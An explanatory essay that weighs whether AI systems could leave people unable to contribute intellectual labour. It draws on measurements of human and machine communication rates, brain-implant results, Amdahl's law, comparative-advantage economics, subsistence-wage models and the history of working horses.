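# Whether AI systems could do intellectual work without people, now and over the long run

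## The claim and what it would have to mean

Intellectual labour is work that consists of processing information, such as research, design, writing, planning and deciding. Until the mid-twentieth century, people did almost all of it, with some help from paper, slide rules and adding machines. Computers then took over much of the calculation and record-keeping, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing range of tasks that used to need an educated person. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how far this will go. Some expect people to keep contributing indefinitely, because machine time is costly, people and machines differ, or some work depends on what people want. Others expect human intellectual work to lose all or nearly all of its value.

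One argument for the pessimistic view is that computer components exchange information over wires, fibres and radio links far faster than people can by voice or hand. According to this argument, a large system of such components could get anything a person might offer sooner, and more reliably, from another component. The claim is that this speed will leave people unable to contribute intellectual labour, and that this becomes clearest over a long period, such as a thousand years.

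### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, with one step that its proponents usually leave unstated, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computer hardware is standardised. Its solid parts stay in place and keep their properties, so two chips of one design behave alike wherever a factory makes them. Human brains and bodies vary.
2. Hardware processes information faster and more consistently than brains do, because electrons or light carry its signals, while brains rely partly on the movement of chemical messengers. Hardware also stores what it receives exactly, whereas people forget and distort.
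3. Machine components send information to one another at high bandwidth, which means many bits per second. People have to speak, gesture or type.
4. In a mature population of machines, components will therefore get their information from one another and hardly ever from people.
5. A participant that is slower, less consistent and worse connected than the rest has nothing to contribute. (This is the unstated step.)
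6. So people could not contribute intellectual labour to such a population.

Steps 1 to 3 concern engineering and biology and seem broadly right. On step 2, however, consistent hardware does not guarantee consistent answers, since a language model running on identical chips can answer the same question differently twice. Proponents grant that brains use less energy than computers to process the same amount of information, but reply that society can build enough power stations to make up the difference.

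The argument depends most on step 5, which has the least support. Bandwidth measures how much information gets through per second, not how much that information is worth. A one-line message that points out a mistaken assumption takes a few hundred bits and can save months of work. To conclude that people are useless because they communicate slowly, a proponent also has to claim that the machines would already have found whatever a person might tell them, or that the delay of waiting for it would outweigh its value. These two claims need different evidence.

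The argument is part of the philosopher Forrest Landry's wider case that nobody could keep advanced AI safe for people over the long run. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, covers physical labour, intelligence and reproduction as things people could offer machines in exchange for protection. Remmelt Ellen, who helped with that summary and is program coordinator of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, has counted more than ten attempts to condense Landry's arguments. Landry's full conclusion, that all carbon-based life will end, needs many further premises about chemistry, evolution and control, but the step about intellectual labour does not depend on them.

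The lay summary covers that step only briefly. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as any machine with "self-agency" and the ability to expand itself, whereas the term more usually means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. The summary argues that, given abundant energy, machine intelligence will eventually exceed human intelligence, and that machines are unlikely to value human intellect because "they are not dependent on it for their own growth and development". That inference is too quick, because machines could value human intellect without depending on it.

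The claim is also ambiguous about what human work must contribute to. In Landry's setting, human work counts only if it helps machines persist and grow, whereas in an ordinary economy it counts if somebody is willing to pay for it, even a person with no interest in the growth of machines. One commenter objected that the lay summary shows only that people would be of no instrumental use to an AI that nobody had built to care about them. If the objection is right, the value of human work in a machine economy depends partly on the goals the builders gave the machines, and measuring bandwidth cannot reveal those goals.

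### Four readings

"People could not contribute" can mean at least four things:

- Capability: machines can do every kind of intellectual work that people do.
- Self-sufficiency: machines can keep running and expand with no human input.
- No contribution: adding human work to what the machines do leaves the result no better.
- Not worth the cost: human work makes the result better, but by less than it costs to use.

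Much of the writing that follows Landry's line of argument is about self-sufficiency. *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the LessWrong forum, which Ellen last edited in July 2025, defines "fully autonomous AI" as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintaining itself "without the need for humans or other organic life". A system could meet that definition and still benefit from human help.

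For example, suppose a laboratory run entirely by machines finds 1,000 useful new materials a year and also builds, repairs and powers its own equipment. This laboratory is both capable and self-sufficient. Now suppose an experienced chemist gives it an hour of advice a week for a year, which leads to three materials that the machines would have missed. Economists call those three materials the marginal product of the chemist's time, meaning the extra output from adding one more unit of an input (here a year of weekly advice) while everything else stays the same.

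The advice also takes up machine time, because the laboratory must put its questions into a form that the chemist can follow and then check the replies. If that time would otherwise have yielded one material, the laboratory comes out two ahead. If it would have yielded five, the laboratory does better alone, even though the chemist's ideas were good. If the machines would have come up with all of those ideas anyway, the marginal product is zero. The laboratory's ability to do everything by itself is the same in all three cases.

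Let F(M, H) be the output from machine resources M together with H hours of human work, and let c(H) be the full cost of using those hours, in the same units. Capability and self-sufficiency are statements about F(M, 0), what the machines achieve alone. Even a large F(M, 0) does not determine F(M, H) − F(M, 0), the difference that human work makes. "No contribution" means that this difference is zero or negative, and "not worth the cost" means that it is positive but smaller than c(H).

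The cost c(H) includes the pay the chemist asks for. Advice worth two materials a year might earn the chemist something, but far less than a living. So even a firm finding that human work keeps some value would not show that people could earn a living from it.

A defender of the claim could answer that capability should mean something stronger, namely that machines alone do every task at least as well as any team that includes people. It would then follow that people make "no contribution", but only because the definition already includes that. Comparing machines alone with mixed teams would show whether machines meet this definition for a given kind of work.

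If people add nothing to any kind of work, machines must already be able to do whatever people can do, so "no contribution" implies capability. Self-sufficiency is less closely tied to capability. In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry argued that economic pressure would push people out of machine production over a few generations even if the machines were much less intelligent than people.

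Even if machines were better than people at everything, people could still have useful work to do. The standard argument for this in economics is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to do so than other producers would, even if another producer makes everything better. The laboratory has limited machine time, so giving the chemist a task at which the machines are only slightly better frees the machines for one at which they are far better. This argument assumes that machine time stays scarce and that handing work over takes few resources, and it does not set a lower limit on the chemist's wage.

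### Partnership as a phase

The idea that people and computers will think together only for a time is an old one. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work between decisions. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but predicted a "fairly long interim" during which the main intellectual advances would come from people and computers working together. He left open even whether people would always set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

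Licklider did not claim to know how long the interim would last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

Licklider began from the same fact as the bandwidth argument, that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices", but drew the opposite conclusion for the interim. He noted that the human nervous system has many channels active at once. Computers were fast and accurate, but they could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and halted when they met a case their programmers had not foreseen. Because people and computers were so different, each could supply what the other lacked.

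Much of that contrast has since disappeared. Modern AI chips perform thousands of operations in parallel, and language models can handle loosely worded requests that no computer of 1960 could have. Licklider's list of human strengths is therefore weak support for partnership today. The structure of his reasoning has held up better. A partner can still be useful despite a narrow channel if it provides something the other side cannot readily produce.

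The essay also proposes a practical remedy for the mismatch in speed. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so Licklider suggested that it divide its time among many users. A participant's slowness matters little when the machine can do other work in the meantime. It matters more when the rest of a job depends on the reply, or when the deadline is short. Licklider thought that business usually moved slowly enough for briefings and conferences, but that a military commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision.

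Licklider's record of his own work illustrates two more terms from economics, substitute and complement. In 1957 he tracked the hours he meant to spend on technical thinking and found that about 85 per cent went on preparing to think: finding information, converting other people's data into comparable form, and plotting graphs. The plotting took hours, but once the graphs existed, the relations in them were immediately obvious. Licklider admitted that observing only himself proves little about anyone else. A machine that plots graphs is a substitute for the hours of plotting because it takes their place. It is also a complement to the judgement that follows because having more of it makes that judgement more valuable: someone who gets graphs in seconds can draw many more conclusions in a day. If a later machine can also read the graphs, it becomes a substitute for the judgement too.

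Computers were already much faster than people in 1960, and people did not run out of intellectual work in the decades that followed. Speed and bandwidth alone therefore cannot be enough to replace people. They matter once machines can also do the part of the job that the person was doing, and even then we would still need to know the marginal product and the cost of human work.

### What kinds of evidence can reach how far

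The evidence on these readings covers very different spans of time. Measured limits on human speech and typing may hold for as long as human bodies stay as they are, whereas figures for machines go out of date within years. The results of economic models apply to any period in which their assumptions hold. Experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams usually last hours or weeks and test the systems available at the time. Chess and Go offer a longer record, since machines overtook the best players roughly three decades ago in chess and one decade ago in Go, but both games have fixed rules and an agreed winner. Observations of AI in mathematics, research and paid work in 2025 and 2026 are evidence about what people add now, which may change within months.

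Expert forecasts seldom look more than several decades ahead. Nobody can observe anything about a thousand years from now, and extrapolating a trend that far means little. That leaves only conditional reasoning about what would follow if machine time were still scarce, or if people still connected to machines only through their senses and their hands.

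## Measurements of how fast people and machines exchange information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. People speak and type at between 4 and 40 bits per second, while a single AI chip can exchange trillions of bits per second with neighbouring chips. Machines are clearly much faster, but the ratio of these figures exaggerates the gap, because the human figures include only information that makes a difference to a task, while the chip figures include everything the wire can carry.

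### Speech, typing and reading

For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 adults reading 15 short texts aloud, each adult in one of 17 languages. They measured syllables per second, excluding longer pauses, and used large collections of written text to estimate how many bits of information a syllable carries, given the previous syllable in the word. A syllable that carries 5 bits is as hard to guess as one drawn from 32 equally likely candidates. The estimates ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese, but speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to talk more slowly, which nearly cancels the difference. Speech averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.

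The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, consider 39 bits per second too high because language is more predictable than that method allows for. They use Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English text, read in context, carries only about one bit per character. At five characters per word, a fast typist copying 120 words a minute then produces 10 bits per second, and someone speaking 160 words a minute produces 13. Zheng and Meister gathered similar estimates for many other tasks. The estimates are based on how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time, ignoring differences that do not affect the task, such as how hard the typist hits the keys.

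| Task | Measurement | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | Reaction time as the number of lamps grows | about 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | One of about 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (2018 record) | One of about 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
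| Silent reading | Characters per second, at one bit each | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising an object | About half a second per object | 30 to 50 |

The cube and card contests are useful cases because finger speed matters little while the player is only looking. If muscles were the main limit, players should take in information much faster than they give it out, but in these contests they do not.

Several of these performers are champions, and most people are slower. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues tested about 168,000 volunteers for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018). The volunteers averaged 52 words a minute, and only the fastest tenth exceeded about 78. At one bit per character, the average is a little over 4 bits per second. The volunteers were users of a typing-test website and were copying sentences, so the study does not show how fast people write when they also have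 to decide what to say.

Reading is faster, though not as fast as many textbooks used to claim. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. That is about 20 bits per second, somewhat below the range in the table. So 10 bits per second seems right to within a factor of about five, which is close enough for a comparison with machines.

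Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The calculation treats each group as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, so the figure is probably much too high. In any case, intellectual work produces sentences, designs and decisions, none of which require a record of the worker's posture.

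*More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, by the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026), raises a more relevant doubt. All these measurements are of information that passes through a body, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never leaves the brain. If one exists, a device that reads the brain directly might be able to transmit it.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records neural activity and turns it into text, speech or the movement of a cursor. Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his implant company, aims to give people a connection fast enough to be "symbiotic with AI". The systems people have used so far are slower than ordinary speech.

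An implant reported in March 2026 let two paralysed people type on a virtual keyboard. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one of them typed as fast as an able-bodied person texting on a phone. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* (2026) gives the speed as about 22 words a minute, or a little under 2 bits per second. Implants that decode speech are faster. Zheng and Meister cite one from 2023 that reached 62 words a minute.

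In November 2026 a team in Shanghai reported decoding Mandarin speech from the brain activity of a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) gives a rate of about 80 characters a minute, with over 95 per cent accuracy, when she attempted to speak aloud, and about 110, with over 90 per cent accuracy, when she spoke silently. A Mandarin character is normally one syllable, so Coupé and colleagues' range for the information in a syllable puts 110 characters a minute at roughly 9 to 15 bits per second, against 39 for natural speech on the same scale.

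Implants have also become more reliable and quicker to respond. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a speech implant from the University of California, Davis was 99 per cent accurate over two years of independent daily use by one man with ALS. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a version that turns brain signals directly into sound with a delay of 10 milliseconds. On reanalysis, listeners could make out 94 per cent of the words, though outside experts still wanted to see tests in real time. Devices that need no surgery perform far worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people pointing at targets achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with a headset.

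Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, over 200 bits per second, on the company's own benchmark. Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024*, which notes that this result is preclinical, puts Neuralink's rate in human use at 8 to 10 bits per second. The benchmark measures how much information the hardware can extract from neural tissue, not how fast a person can express anything.

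Jiang explains why recording more brain activity may not let people communicate much faster. More electrodes give a clearer view of brain activity, but much of that activity consists of words the person considered and rejected, movements they cancelled, or things they noticed. Somebody still has to decide which of it counts as a statement, and that may take about as long as it does now. Jiang expects real gains at first, partly because software can predict the intended words and spare the user some choices, but diminishing returns after that. Zheng and Meister go further and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so that "Musk could just use a telephone". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get around the limit, and added that nobody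 knows why it exists.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The implant patients had lost speech or movement, and their doctors were trying to restore a normal rate, so the results cannot show that a faster rate is impossible. Still, anyone defending a role for people in intellectual work should not count on implants to close the gap.

### Links between machines

Each Blackwell chip from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can exchange 1.8 terabytes (14.4 trillion bits) per second directly with other chips in the same group, counting both directions. Nvidia states twice that rate for its next generation, Rubin. Between racks in a data centre, a single network adapter can carry 800 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second continuously for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The adapter could transmit that much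 in about 0.04 seconds.

However, much of the traffic between chips is more like the traffic inside one brain than communication between agents. Engineers split a large model across many chips, which then have to swap partial results throughout the calculation. Brains compare quite well with chips on this kind of traffic. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If all of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons did the same, they would transmit a trillion bits per second in total, about a fourteenth of the Blackwell figure. This calculation is crude, since many neurons carry overlapping information and not all fire at that rate. But it suggests that people's main disadvantage is in getting information out of their heads.

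AI agents that work together mostly send one another text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and commercial services commonly deliver between 50 and a few hundred tokens per second. At three-quarters of a word per token and one bit per character, 50 tokens per second is 37.5 words per second, or about 190 bits per second, which is 19 times the rate of the fast typist. A report of 100,000 words would take Brysbaert's average reader seven hours to read, while a model can usually read it within a minute or two. These advantages are big, but far smaller than the trillion-fold ratio between a chip's connections and a person's speech.

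Models can also exchange information without text. Before choosing each token, a model computes long lists of numbers that represent the passage so far and what might follow. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A list of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 128,000 bits, over 7,000 times as much. Researchers have connected pairs of models so that one passes these internal states to the other, sometimes through a small additional network trained to translate between them. Jiang's warning about electrodes also applies here, since most of those bits may be redundant or useless to the receiver. Even so, this work seems to support the claim better than chip specifications do, because it would give machines a way to share half-formed thoughts that people don't have. Experiments on teams of models are needed to show whether it makes them more productive.

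### Energy

Proponents of the claim concede that the brain has an energy advantage, and in watts it is large. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. A Blackwell chip draws about 1,000, not counting cooling and networking, and a large model needs several chips. The comparison per unit of computation is much less certain, because estimates of how many computer operations would match a brain differ by factors of thousands.

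An AI model may use less energy than a brain per word of finished text. If a 1,000-watt chip serves ten agents at once, each writing 37.5 words per second, it uses 2.7 joules per word. A brain using 20 watts while its owner types 52 words a minute uses about 23. But the brain uses less per finished word if the model writes nine or more words of trial reasoning for each word it delivers, as models working on hard problems often do. The chip's figure also leaves out the energy used to train the model, whereas the brain learns on the same 20 watts.

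A living person's brain uses its 20 watts whether or not anyone consults it, so asking for an opinion takes almost no additional energy. Energy use is therefore a poor reason to leave people out, but if machines have plenty of energy, it is not much of a reason to include people either.

### From slow communication to useless work

The measurements strongly support one part of the argument, that people could not follow most of what a large population of machines was doing. If 1,000 agents, a small number for a large company, each write 37.5 words per second around the clock, they produce about 3.2 billion words a day. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 28,000 working days, or more than a century, to read one day's output.

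Managers do not read everything their staff write either. The same reader could instead read a daily 115-word report from each of the 1,000 agents. These reports would be useful only if the agents were good at picking out what the reader needed to know and reported it honestly. If so, the reader might be able to correct a serious mistake with one sentence.

A correction of that kind needs very little bandwidth. Picking one of a million options takes 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly over a million, and a person can convey that in two seconds at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give the example of Twenty Questions, in which twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any of about a million things. Short messages can convey a lot because of what both sides already know. Jiang notes that in ordinary conversation, a few words can draw on a shared language, a shared history and whatever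 both speakers are looking at.

The two seconds do not include the time needed to make a good choice. Considering each of the million options for one second would take about 35 eight-hour days. The short message is valuable only if the person already has knowledge or judgement that picks out the right option quickly, and the machines lack it. If the machines can predict the person's choice with 99 per cent confidence, confirmation gives them about a seventieth of a bit. A surprising answer is not necessarily a good one, since a person who chose at random would send the full 20 bits and contribute nothing.

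Delay is a more serious problem than bandwidth, and Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how serious. Suppose that people's steps take up a share h of the original time for a job and cannot go any faster, while the machines' steps become s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

In a 100-hour project, for example, people's decisions might take five hours and machine work 95. If the machines become 100 times faster, their part shrinks to 57 minutes. The project then takes 5.95 hours, so it runs about 17 times faster, and people's share of the time rises from 5 to 84 per cent. With infinitely fast machines, the project would still take five hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 20 times.

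This gives anyone who wants to finish quickly a strong reason to remove people, since the project would take under an hour without them. But the law assumes that the human steps have to happen, and it doesn't measure their marginal product, meaning how much worse the result would be if the machines skipped them.

People can also reduce the delay while staying involved. If ten people can split the five hours of decisions evenly, that part takes half an hour, and the project runs 69 times faster instead of 17. If the machines consult people only on the hardest points, for six minutes in total, and make the other decisions themselves at the new speed, the project runs about 91 times faster. Machines that have other projects to work on don't need to wait at all, which was Licklider's reason for sharing one computer among many users. The number of projects completed then depends on how many human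 hours each one needs. One person working 40 hours a week could supply the five hours of decisions for eight projects a week, however quickly the machines finished their part.

None of this helps much when the task itself is too fast for people. Zheng and Meister observe that roads suit creatures that process 10 bits per second. They expect engineers to redesign roads for machines once the last human driver retires, and say people should then keep off them. Some intellectual work, such as trading shares within a fraction of a second, is already too fast for people. Most research, design and policy work is not, at least while experiments, construction and other people's decisions take days or years. Machines might shorten many of those waits, which would make human delays matter more.

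Parallel work has a limit too, because the number of people does not grow with the number of machines. If all eight billion people read for eight hours a day, they could keep up with at most about 280 million agents writing at the speed assumed above. Beyond that, the share of machine output that any person sees must fall, and with enough growth it could approach zero. People's contribution need not fall with it. We can't tell from bandwidth whether a population of machines a million times larger would have no use for human advice, or would gain far more from each good piece of advice because it could apply it in a million times as many places.

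## Comparative advantage and the cost of dealing with people

Whether machines would have any use for human advice is partly a question about trade. The logic of comparative advantage, which dates back two centuries to the economist David Ricardo, is sound. Most of the disagreement is about two things it leaves out: what a person needs to live on and the effort of dealing with that person.

### A trade with a better producer

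Suppose a company has one AI system and one employee, and each works eight hours a day. The AI system can produce 10 designs or 20 reports an hour. The employee takes one hour to write a report and ten hours to produce a design, so the AI system is 100 times better at designs and 20 times better at reports. The company needs eight reports a day and wants as many designs as it can get.

If the machine does everything, it spends 24 minutes on the reports and makes 76 designs in the other 7.6 hours. If the employee writes the reports, the machine makes 80. The employee's day is therefore worth up to four designs to the company. Working alone, the employee could have made 0.8 of a design that day, so any wage between 0.8 and 4 designs leaves both sides better off.

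If the machine becomes ten times faster at both jobs, the employee's eight reports are still worth at most four designs to the company. The reports would take a tenth of the machine time, but each minute would yield ten times as many designs. The employee's maximum share of output would fall, though, from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The employee does worse if the machine becomes ten times faster at reports alone. The machine could then write all eight in the time it takes to make 0.4 of a design, so the employee should switch to designs, where a day's work is worth only 0.8 of one.

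### The case for well-paid human work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could still have good jobs even though AI may one day be better than people at every task, because the world has a limited amount of compute at any moment and human brains use none of it. In his example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value if AI uses it to work as a doctor for an hour, but $2,000 if AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200 together, so it makes economic sense to employ the human even though the AI is the better doctor.

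Many readers replied that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that cheaper AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the opportunity cost of using AI rises without limit. This seems too strong. The choice between an AI doctor and a human one depends on what the next unit of compute could do elsewhere, not on the total value that compute produces. If the engineering already has all the compute it can use, and the best remaining use is worth $700, that use plus the human doctor's $200 yields $900, less than the $1,000 from an AI doctor. New uses for compute may keep appearing fast enough to prevent this, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

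In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that good jobs are possible but not certain, and that they depend on some limit on the total amount of AI that does not also apply to people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, puts more weight on wages. He says a firm should give a task to a person whenever the wage divided by the person's output is lower than the price of compute divided by the machine's output. In the company above, if machine time costs $600 an hour, a report from the machine costs $30, and the employee can compete at any wage up to $30 an hour. If the machine becomes ten times better at both jobs and its price stays the same, the wage has to fall to $3 an hour or less.

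Hendrickson expects some rise in the price of compute, driven by demand, and some fall in wages relative to it. He argues that running more copies of an AI system doesn't avoid this, because each copy needs compute and so adds to demand. He also expects people to invent new tasks, partly because cheap labour gives firms a reason to look for ways to use it. So people keep a comparative advantage in some work, but they may keep it by working for low wages.

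In this example, the price of a design falls from $60 to $6, so the lower wage of $24 a day still buys four designs. The employee is no worse off if food and housing become cheaper at the same rate. If they don't, $24 a day may not be enough to live on, a danger that Hendrickson himself raises.

### Wages below subsistence

Gains from trade are compatible with any wage, however low. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argues that there is a serious danger of human wages falling below subsistence. He puts the chance at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

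The argument starts from a standard formula for output,

Y = A L^α K^β T^γ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, T is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to one. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, αY/L. If AI can substitute for people in every job, then building more AI systems is like adding workers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If the number of workers, human and artificial, grows a thousandfold while capital and land stay fixed, the wage falls by about 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and doubling the technology level A would restore it. The wage therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines can build factories, power stations and other machines.

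Barnett thinks that technology may keep wages up for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because of physical limits. Even at 1 per cent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Over the thousand years in the claim, the same rate gives a factor of only about 21,000, which does not look impossible. But at 10 per cent a year the factor would be about 10^41, so if AI speeds up progress a great deal, growth could reach the physical limits well before the thousand years are over.

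Historically, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. According to Epoch AI's essay, machines would remove this floor because they could keep working for whatever it costs to run them, which might be less than a person needs for food.

The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows that the conclusion depends on two conditions: machines must be very close substitutes for people, and natural resources must be scarce enough that each additional worker or machine makes the others less productive. If a robot could do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, Trammell argues, that kilowatt-hour would be producing something valuable, so the owners of power stations would charge a lot for it. This is his reply to the common view that nobody would then hire the person.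 Natural resources account for a fairly small part of spending today, so he thinks additional workers and machines reduce each other's productivity only weakly for now. Barnett replied that the two analyses agree on the conditions, and that he finds them plausible in the long run.

Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. But higher living standards would not give anyone a reason to pay for human thinking.

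### Competition for tools, land and energy

Most work requires equipment, and the owners of that equipment may earn more by investing in machines that work without people. Trammell models this by letting investors divide capital between production with people and production without them. They move capital until it earns the same return in both. If fully automated production becomes more profitable, equipment for people therefore has to earn more too, and only the most useful tools remain worth providing.

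If capital's share in human work is one third, a conventional value, a fourfold rise in what capital earns without workers cuts the equipment per worker to an eighth and halves the wage. This happens even if total capital is growing fast and land is not scarce. Technology that makes people more productive can offset the fall, and in this case doubling their productivity is enough. The wage therefore depends on how much people's productivity grows compared with what capital earns without them.

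This competition would extend to intellectual work, because much of it now relies on computers, and increasingly on AI. The people doing it would have to bid for the same compute that could run an AI system in their place. Even a philosopher or a mathematician who can manage with a desk and some paper has to eat, which takes land and energy.

Smith worries about energy more than any other resource, because both people and machines need it. The owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He notes that farms already use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households short. But he argues that chips are also hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If other bottlenecks limit the supply of compute, energy may stay affordable. If they don't, he expects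 governments to step in.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that an appeal to governments is a political argument and no longer an economic one. That seems right. Taxes or limits on data centres might well protect people's livelihoods, but comparative advantage doesn't show that governments will adopt them.

### The retirement of horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose comparative advantage did not keep them in work. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, but that by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

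For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways ruined the long-distance coaches. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the trains brought goods and passengers that needed local transport at either end, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

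Tractors and motor vehicles then took over the local work too. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. On a farm with both, each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles. If that freight earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. Farmers gave up their horses even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

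Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect a better outcome for people than for horses. People and AI differ more in their relative strengths than horses and engines did, people can use new technology to become more productive, and people own the AI systems and can spend the proceeds on one another's work. The first reason is not enough by itself, because the horse and the tractor in the ploughing example also have different relative strengths, and the horse is still replaced. The second is much stronger, since horses could not learn to use tractors, but it protects people only as long as a person with the new tools adds enough to what the tools could do alone. The third supports jobs in general, but the owners might pay people for concerts and care and buy all their research and planning from machines.

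Albrecht makes a similar case for human work as a whole. In his example, machines take over 85 per cent of the economy, and 30 per cent of spending on the rest still goes to workers. Workers would receive 4.5 per cent of all income, which could be a large sum in a rich economy. But the remaining 15 per cent of the economy consists largely of activities such as care for the elderly, surgery, skilled trades and live performance, so the figure for intellectual labour could be much lower.

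A commenter on the horse essay suggested that horses had also become less productive, at least off the farm, because towns rebuilt their roads for cars and no longer had anywhere to tie up a horse. In the same way, a person whose job is mainly communicating with colleagues would find it harder to be useful once 99 per cent of those colleagues were AI systems. The person would be as able as before, but would be surrounded by colleagues who work in a way that suits machines. This is probably the closest the economic debate comes to the bandwidth argument.

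### Ants and the price of an explanation

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) is a reply to the common claim that powerful AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Grace, who works at the research project AI Impacts, argues that humans don't trade with ants because we can't explain a job to them or rely on them to remember the terms five minutes later. Ants could otherwise do a good deal of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that for $5 a day in sugar it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which is much cheaper than a human cleaner.

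AI systems can talk to people, so the communication barrier that hinders trade with ants does not apply. Grace adds that useful trade doesn't require a shared understanding of everything the cleverer side knows. Just telling ants that they should leave the house and that there is honey in the garden would help. She concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do things that people can't.

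Grace is right that communication is possible, but it may take more effort than the work is worth. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that an AI system will often be able to finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person, and that finding the person and agreeing on a price also take time. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) goes further, saying that slow, error-prone people would make more work for the machines than they saved.

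People can turn down help even when it is free. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, gives the example of rich passengers who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis and would turn down even a free ride with a human driver, since any ride takes up their time. The essay notes that, in the most straightforward models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, because people gain from trade. But it also allows that wages might fall to zero, for reasons like this one.

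### When hiring a person pays

The following condition is a simple illustration and comes from none of these works. Let a be the compute that a person's work saves in a day, and c the compute that machines spend on briefing the person, waiting for replies and checking them. Let p be the price of a unit of compute, and s the least daily income the person needs. Hiring pays only if

p(a − c) ≥ s.

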